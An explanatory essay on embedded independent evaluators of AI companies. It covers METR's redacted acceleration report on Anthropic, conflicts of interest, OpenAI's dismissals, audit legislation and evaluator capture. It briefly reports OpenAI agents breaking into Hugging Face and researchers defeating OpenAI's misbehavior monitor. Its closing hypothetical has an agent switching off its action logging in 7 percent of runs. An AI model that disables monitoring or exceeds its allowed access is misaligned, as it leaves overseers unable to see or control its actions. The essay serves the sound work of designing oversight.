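METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the company's unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements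 of them, much as bank examiners often rely on a bank's internal reports.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, in which a grader can tell whether the answer is right. The majority would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

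The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the test tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

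The result also depends on the earlier rate. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow, and a normal year would have brought 13 points, the acceleration relative to a normal year would be only about 1.5. METR acknowledged this possibility. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than others do.

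METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, but called this estimate very uncertain. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Speeding up individual tasks also doesn't speed up the company by as much, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

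People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them. But METR found no shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months, so it saw a serious risk that the acceleration would keep growing. It was not sure, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### What the private risk report contained

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly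 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions fit a figure of 1.97, so the public version was not false. But a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below a doubling, when its own staff thought it might already have reached one. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Nobody could have established this without the private version.

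The wording matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes thresholds for automated research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at METR, went further after reading the main report, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger thezvi quoted her statement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

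### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. For this project, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it disclosed both. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and marked other gaps in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

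Perhaps METR's most alarming claim is that nothing obvious would slow Anthropic down in the next year. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR admits that its view of them kept changing and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. An outside economist or a rival laboratory might interpret the data differently, but neither can see it. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

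Outsiders can read a bank's accounts but not its examiner's opinion. At Anthropic, METR published its opinion, but the company kept most of the data secret. Outsiders therefore can't check the opinion now, though later events may show them whether METR was right.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made the work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said the company was still weighing the question, and he promised a report with its own analysis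 in the following weeks.

The safety argument is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to train models twice as efficiently, publishing the method would help every competitor and probably shorten the time left to prepare. The same secret is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to the Associated Press. METR could tell which reason led to a given cut, but someone who reads only the redacted version can't. According to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

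McCandlish also wrote that this work began well before that of the embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The report therefore does not test the terms announced in October, under which Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information. Those terms might have let METR publish more, depending on how Anthropic defines the categories. If the categories include anything that might help a competitor, a future report from the embedded team could omit about as much as this one.

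### Accenture's part

The other embedded evaluator is a business, Faculty, the specialist AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty is to test models by attacking them, check their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. In mid-October the partnership was still at an early stage, and Faculty had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

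Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It conceded in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

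Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group within Accenture, training on Claude for about 30,000 of Accenture's staff, and a center, funded by both companies, to design new AI products for clients. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt the models that Faculty is supposed to assess. A damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture sales as well as its evaluation fee.

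A group of evaluators has objected to such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide, arguing that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture clearly fails that standard. The signatories would gain from a rule that kept out a large competitor, but that doesn't make the rule wrong. In its 15 October announcement, Anthropic lists independence as one of the things an evaluator needs, explaining that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. How far Accenture meets Anthropic's test depends on how large its Claude business is relative to the rest of its work.

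Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses and governments use AI. Accenture also has far more staff than METR. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability center at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the supply of evaluators was "not robust enough right now". A rule that excluded everyone with commercial ties would leave only a handful of small nonprofits to evaluate the largest AI companies, at least until somebody else paid for more evaluators.

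### OpenAI's pledge and the three dismissals

OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside assessors, but it was slower to settle the terms. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with evaluators and would give details in the coming weeks.

OpenAI had already let outsiders look into its problems. Two METR employees and a contractor wrote a report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR took no payment for it. On 22 October METR published the results of another project. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior by its own models, and they found several new vulnerabilities. Each project had a defined subject and an end, whereas an embedded evaluator stays and can follow a problem from month to month.

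Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account and repeated its commitment to embedding assessors.

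CNBC had only the two sides' statements, and both may describe the same conduct. If an employee told an evaluator something that the company had not cleared for release, OpenAI could call it mishandling of information and the employee could call it cooperation with a safety review. Carmen Segarra and the New York Fed also gave incompatible accounts of her dismissal, but she had recordings that outsiders could check those accounts against.

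Whoever is right, clear contracts would have helped. Evaluators learn where to look partly from employees, who need to know beforehand what they may discuss. A company can reasonably forbid staff to hand over customers' data or a model's code. But if the rules are vague, a careful employee will tell an evaluator only what a manager has approved, and will leave out things the evaluator most needs to hear. METR's proposal for private interviews with staff addresses this problem if the company also promises not to punish people for what they tell the interviewer.

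### A voluntary accord and the first laws

Nothing described so far depends on a law that compels Anthropic or OpenAI to admit an evaluator. The nearest thing to a national standard is a one-page accord that President Donald Trump presented to technology executives at the White House in late September. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC noted that the new arrangements left open who should pay evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to. Anthropic and METR had to bargain over these same points.

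States have begun to legislate. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on what their supporters call independent verification organizations. One sets up a framework for these organizations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed such organizations in 2025. Under its proposal, a government would license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, so an evaluator would answer to the state for its license as well as to the company for access.

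A registry would make it easier to find out who the auditors are, and a state could presumably remove an auditor who breaks its rules. But a registry doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements but that California could help set the rules in the meantime.

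The federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. One of its main provisions covers independent verification organizations, and Fathom helped draft the language. Lehane told reporters that he had met one of the sponsors to support that part of the bill. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight evaluators would come to depend on AI companies for revenue and might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favor. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Licensing would reduce that pressure only if the government also kept companies from choosing the most accommodating licensed evaluator.

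Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which leaked. The blogger thezvi describes it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

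## Would evaluators inside AI companies be captured?

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, and some of those examiners came to defer to the bank or to their own cautious superiors. The argument that AI evaluators will go the same way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Embedded evaluators depend on the company for information and goodwill.
2. They share its staff's outlook and job market.
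3. Outsiders can't fully check their findings.
4. Therefore, the evaluators' judgments will drift toward the company's.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making this argument. It says that independent evaluation is exposed to capture because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and it describes embedding as an early symptom. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in who gets this work.

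Even if all the premises are true, evaluators might not be captured, because other pressures may push them to stay impartial. METR's donors pay for independent judgment, and Anthropic would gain little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody trusted.

### How the two jobs compare

The table compares resident examiners at large US banks with METR's six-person team at Anthropic.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
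|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information | Statutory right to see every record and question every employee | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Removal | The bank can't remove them, but their own agency can | No law stops Anthropic from ending their access |
| Funding | Bank fees at the OCC; mainly income from securities at the Federal Reserve | Donations, plus free use of companies' AI models |
| Headcount | At SVB, 20 approved in 2021 and 15 in place 18 months later | 6 |
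| Pay | Agency salaries; banks can offer more | Base salaries close to AI companies', but no shares |
| Social ties | Years of contact with the same managers | Desks at Anthropic, and a small shared profession |
| Length of posting | Five years for the OCC's examiner-in-charge | Began in October 2026 |
| Publication | A crime without authorization | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories |
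| Other overseers | Often a second federal agency or a state | Evaluators with less access |

METR's team is much freer to publish and has cleaner funding than the OCC's examiners, but its access is much less secure.

The team is also small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The comparison with banks is a little unfair, since examiners cover a bank's whole business and METR is concerned mainly with whether developers could lose control of their AI. Still, evaluators who can't read everything will rely on summaries that Anthropic's staff wrote, and they can absorb the company's view from those summaries without liking anyone who works there. The OTS similarly relied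 on Washington Mutual's own database to track whether the bank was fixing its problems.

METR would struggle to send more people. Its team at Anthropic already takes up more than a tenth of its full-time staff, and five such teams would take up more than half.

### Access by invitation

Bank examiners have not always used their legal right to information. At Wells Fargo, they could have tested hundreds of sales complaints but accepted an executive's explanation instead. Dependence on a firm's goodwill is therefore partly a habit, which a law can't fix. The legal right still helps, because examiners can ask unwelcome questions without worrying about whether they will be invited back.

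METR and Redwood Research had to consider this when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

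That admission is the best direct evidence for the argument. Nobody offered the evaluators money or a job. Their motive was public-spirited, since a report that frightened companies away could leave the next incident without an outside investigation. But the same reasoning will favor gentler wording after every incident. To their credit, the evaluators disclosed the pressure themselves, whereas the public would never have learned of a similar compromise in a letter to a bank.

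Companies can also shape evaluations through contracts. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. People familiar with the October talks said the two sides were discussing whether a company's employees should watch embedded evaluators at work, and whether to bar those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Both measures would protect trade secrets. But employees would probably say less to an evaluator while a colleague was watching. Bank supervisors learn whether a bank's explanations are unusual by asking several banks the same questions, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't make that comparison.

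Working without a company's permission is also difficult. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that people who probe AI models on their own risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper on verification organizations, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

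METR has some protection because Anthropic's chief executive has publicly promised this access, and expelling the team after a critical report would embarrass him. But it would be harder to prove that employees had become slower to answer questions or had stopped inviting evaluators to meetings.

New laws could help more. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and the federal FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A company that must admit an auditor can't threaten to keep all auditors out, but it can still replace a strict one if it chooses its own auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

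The premise about access is therefore true, and it applies more strongly to AI evaluators than to bank examiners.

### Money, jobs and a shared outlook

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines evaluator capture as what happens when an evaluator depends on revenue from the companies it assesses and so becomes a less useful source of information about them. It compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before 2008, took payment from the issuers of the bonds they rated. The paper explores the risk by simulating a market, which became slightly less concentrated when language models played the participants but more concentrated in a simpler version. These results don't show how often real evaluators are captured.

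Evaluators differ in what they will take from AI companies:

- METR takes free tokens but no money, and it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers.
- AVERI, which audits AI companies, refuses cash from leading developers and their executives but accepts credits for running models from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).
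- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, generally asks for a fair market price from whoever commissions its work. It refuses payment that depends on the result, as it explains in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

Apollo's rule prevents a company from buying a particular answer, but the company can still decline to commission the next evaluation. Free credits create less dependence on the company, though large tests can use many tokens. If a company stopped providing credits, METR could replace some of them with its donors' money.

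METR is also less likely than a government agency to lose staff over pay, since it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. But as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer, and at a company about to go public, shares may be more tempting than salary. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts already own shares in AI companies, and says that auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. Apollo Research excludes staff with such a stake from the relevant evaluation.

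Worry about the local economy explained bank examiners' leniency better than hopes of a job in banking did. This suggests that, for evaluators inside AI companies, sharing the company's outlook deserves more attention as a source of capture than job prospects do.

METR and Anthropic share much of their outlook. METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, a danger Anthropic also takes seriously. METR also helped invent the kind of safety policy that Anthropic and most other large developers later adopted, so it judges Anthropic partly by a type of rule that METR itself proposed.

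This need not make METR lenient. People who fear a catastrophe have a strong reason not to give false reassurance, and working beside others with the same fear could make them more alarmed. A shared outlook is more likely to affect which questions METR's evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks and on the models themselves, and neglect everyday uses such as screening job applicants. They warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. The examiners at Wells Fargo similarly overlooked harm that did not threaten the bank's survival.

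### What readers can check

Outsiders can check much more of an AI evaluator's work than of a bank examiner's, though not all of it. Even METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic identified which findings depended on hidden evidence.

METR also lets readers see how its reviews change. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. The OCC's examiners, by contrast, had to delete their drafts. Even with METR's practice, though, readers couldn't tell if evaluators had dropped a finding before the first version was published.

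Colleagues outside the walled-off team can't easily notice such an omission either. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to siloed within the organization. METR needs such rules for companies to trust it with their secrets.

METR's *Updates* page lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic between October 2025 and 5 November 2026, and the later ones are not obviously milder. Its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November count against the idea that repeated contact quickly makes an evaluator compliant. But METR did nearly all of this work before its team moved into Anthropic, and a separate group wrote the November report, so the record is weak evidence of how a year working there would affect evaluators' judgment.

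The argument is most convincing about small decisions. An evaluator protecting future access will probably choose milder wording, let a minor point go or accept a plausible explanation when time is short. The argument is less convincing about a report's main conclusion, because METR can publish that without permission, and its reputation would suffer if later events showed it had covered up a danger. Small concessions can still add up, as Washington Mutual's repeated requests for more time did.

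### If the evaluators worked for a government

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a system much closer to bank supervision. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted government supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff at any level. They could also choose how to respond to what they learned, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a license.

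This would reverse the dependence on goodwill, because the company would need the supervisor's permission. But the second premise would become more of a problem. Wills warns that supervisors can grow too deferential, which he calls a weak form of capture, and that the risk is greatest when companies pay far more than the government. He suggests that agencies can still attract talented people by offering them the chance to serve the public and make real decisions. He concludes that capture and the other drawbacks he lists, such as arbitrary decisions and leaks of company secrets, do not defeat the case for supervision.

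That may be right, but the bank cases show that having powers is not enough. The OTS could have issued an order against Washington Mutual's lending at any time and never did. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed, a condition that capture threatens.

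Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe, and having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them. They reason that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, which would also soon be out of date. They also want governments to build expertise urgently. Until that happens, an inexperienced official would have to argue about the meaning of "safe" with the people who built the system. At the New York Fed, a vague standard gave Carmen Segarra's superiors room to overrule her and decide that Goldman's code of conduct counted as a policy.

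The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers agree to share. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. Neither has a general legal right to demand a model, so both have the evaluator's problem with access as well as the government's problem with pay. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft federal bill of June 2026 would make CAISI the main body licensing private verifiers. CAISI would then have to guard against capture by the verifiers too.

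The European Union's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents to the office. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which the office is part of, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers. A company can't end this oversight by declining to renew a contract, although the office still has to find people who understand what the company gives it.

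The AI Office gets some of that understanding from METR, which earns a small part of its income by advising the office on the risk of losing control of AI. METR also lists the UK institute among its funders and partners. These ties don't compromise METR's independence from Anthropic, and government money may strengthen it. But METR, the UK institute and the AI Office aren't three separate checks on a company, because if METR underestimated a danger, the other two could easily make the same mistake.

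### The objection to keeping evaluators at a distance

Moving evaluators out of the building is the obvious remedy for close ties, but they may lose more understanding than they gain independence. An outsider may not know which records exist, whom to ask or when an answer is incomplete. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, a two-day visit would have ended before the fuller transcripts arrived. Kalkar and colleagues also report that developers have given outside evaluators very little time, which makes confident conclusions hard to reach.

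The evidence from bank supervision is mixed. Thrifts took more risks when most of their district's examiners quit, but the staff who brought them back under control came from other districts and had no history with them. At Wells Fargo, supervisors' long familiarity with the bank seems to have made them more likely to believe its explanations.

A bank examiner who moves to another building loses conversations in the corridor but keeps the right to see the loan files. An AI evaluator who gives up a company desk could also lose access to the internal systems, which hold much of what matters in a safety assessment, such as test results, the agents' transcripts and the settings of the monitoring software. The objection therefore supports deep access more strongly than it supports sharing an office.

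Technology might let evaluators study confidential material without working beside the company's staff every day. Carly Tryens, in an article on AVERI's site that MINT Research quotes, favors examining sensitive material inside an enclave, a protected computing environment, as a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Evaluators would still need some private interviews, because employees can mention a test that is missing from the files.

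### One finding under three designs

Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 200 times on programming tasks. In 14 runs, or 7 percent, the agent switches off the software that records its actions. The company has promised to delay any model that does this in more than 5 percent of runs.

The company objects that in eight of the 14 runs, the instructions seemed to allow it. Without those eight, the rate is 6 in 200, or 3 percent, which is low enough for the release to go ahead. Suppose also that a careful, disinterested reader of the transcripts would accept the objection for three of the eight runs. The right figure is then 11 in 200, or 5.5 percent, which is still too high for release. A good evaluator should therefore accept the objection for those three runs and reject it for the other five.

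Under private reporting, the evaluator reports only to the company's managers and board. Because the company doesn't have to fear bad headlines, it may hand over more transcripts, and the evaluator may find problems it would otherwise have missed. But the argument about the eight runs also takes place in private. If the evaluator is tired of arguing or wants another contract, it can accept all eight and write that the model "rarely" interferes with monitoring. The final report then gives 3 percent, and on paper the company has kept its promise. Unless somebody saves the draft, a later investigator will see no sign that the two sides disagreed.

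**Publication with redactions.** Under this arrangement, the evaluator can publish its conclusion without approval, but the company can remove details that would help someone defeat its monitoring, which is a legitimate reason to hide the transcripts. METR (2026) worked under similar conditions in March, when it read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its review covered the redactions in the public version. In the imaginary case, the evaluator can publish the 5.5 percent figure and say that it rejected five of the company's eight objections. Reporters can then ask why the company is releasing the model.

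The company can still soften the result in two ways. It can argue that the rate itself is sensitive, which would leave readers with a vague statement of concern. Agreeing in advance that the company can't redact a rate tied to a public promise would prevent this. The company can also ask for a gentler tone, and an evaluator who wants to return may agree. Publishing the company's objections beside the evaluator's answers would make this less useful, because readers could see what the two had argued about.

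**Two evaluators with independent funding** could each review all 200 transcripts. A common fund would pay them, and someone other than the company would choose them. According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage of AVERI has mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to finance audits. Each evaluator would publish its count before seeing the other's. If one accepted all eight objections and reported 3 percent while the other reported 5.5 percent, both would have to explain the difference, and a third reader could look at the five disputed runs.

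The benefit of a second evaluator depends on how independent the two are. If each has a 30 percent chance of yielding completely, and they yield for unrelated reasons, both will yield in only 9 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3). But if both fear losing access to the same company, the second might yield in 80 percent of the cases in which the first does. Both would then yield in 24 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.8), not much better than the 30 percent with one evaluator. Separate funding removes one common pressure, but the company still controls access. The FDIC, for example, had its own money at stake in Washington Mutual and still had to ask the OTS for permission to read the loan files.

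Two evaluators can also be too harsh. If each wants to look tougher than its rival, both may reject even the three valid objections and report 7 percent. In this case the company would have to delay the model anyway, but if the careful count had been 4.5 percent, the rivalry would have held back a model that met the company's standard. Publishing the reasons for each disputed run would help the company as well as the public.

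A second team costs money, occupies scarce experts and gives thieves another place to steal secrets. It may therefore make sense to use the third design only for results that determine whether a company can release a model, and to let one evaluator publish the rest.
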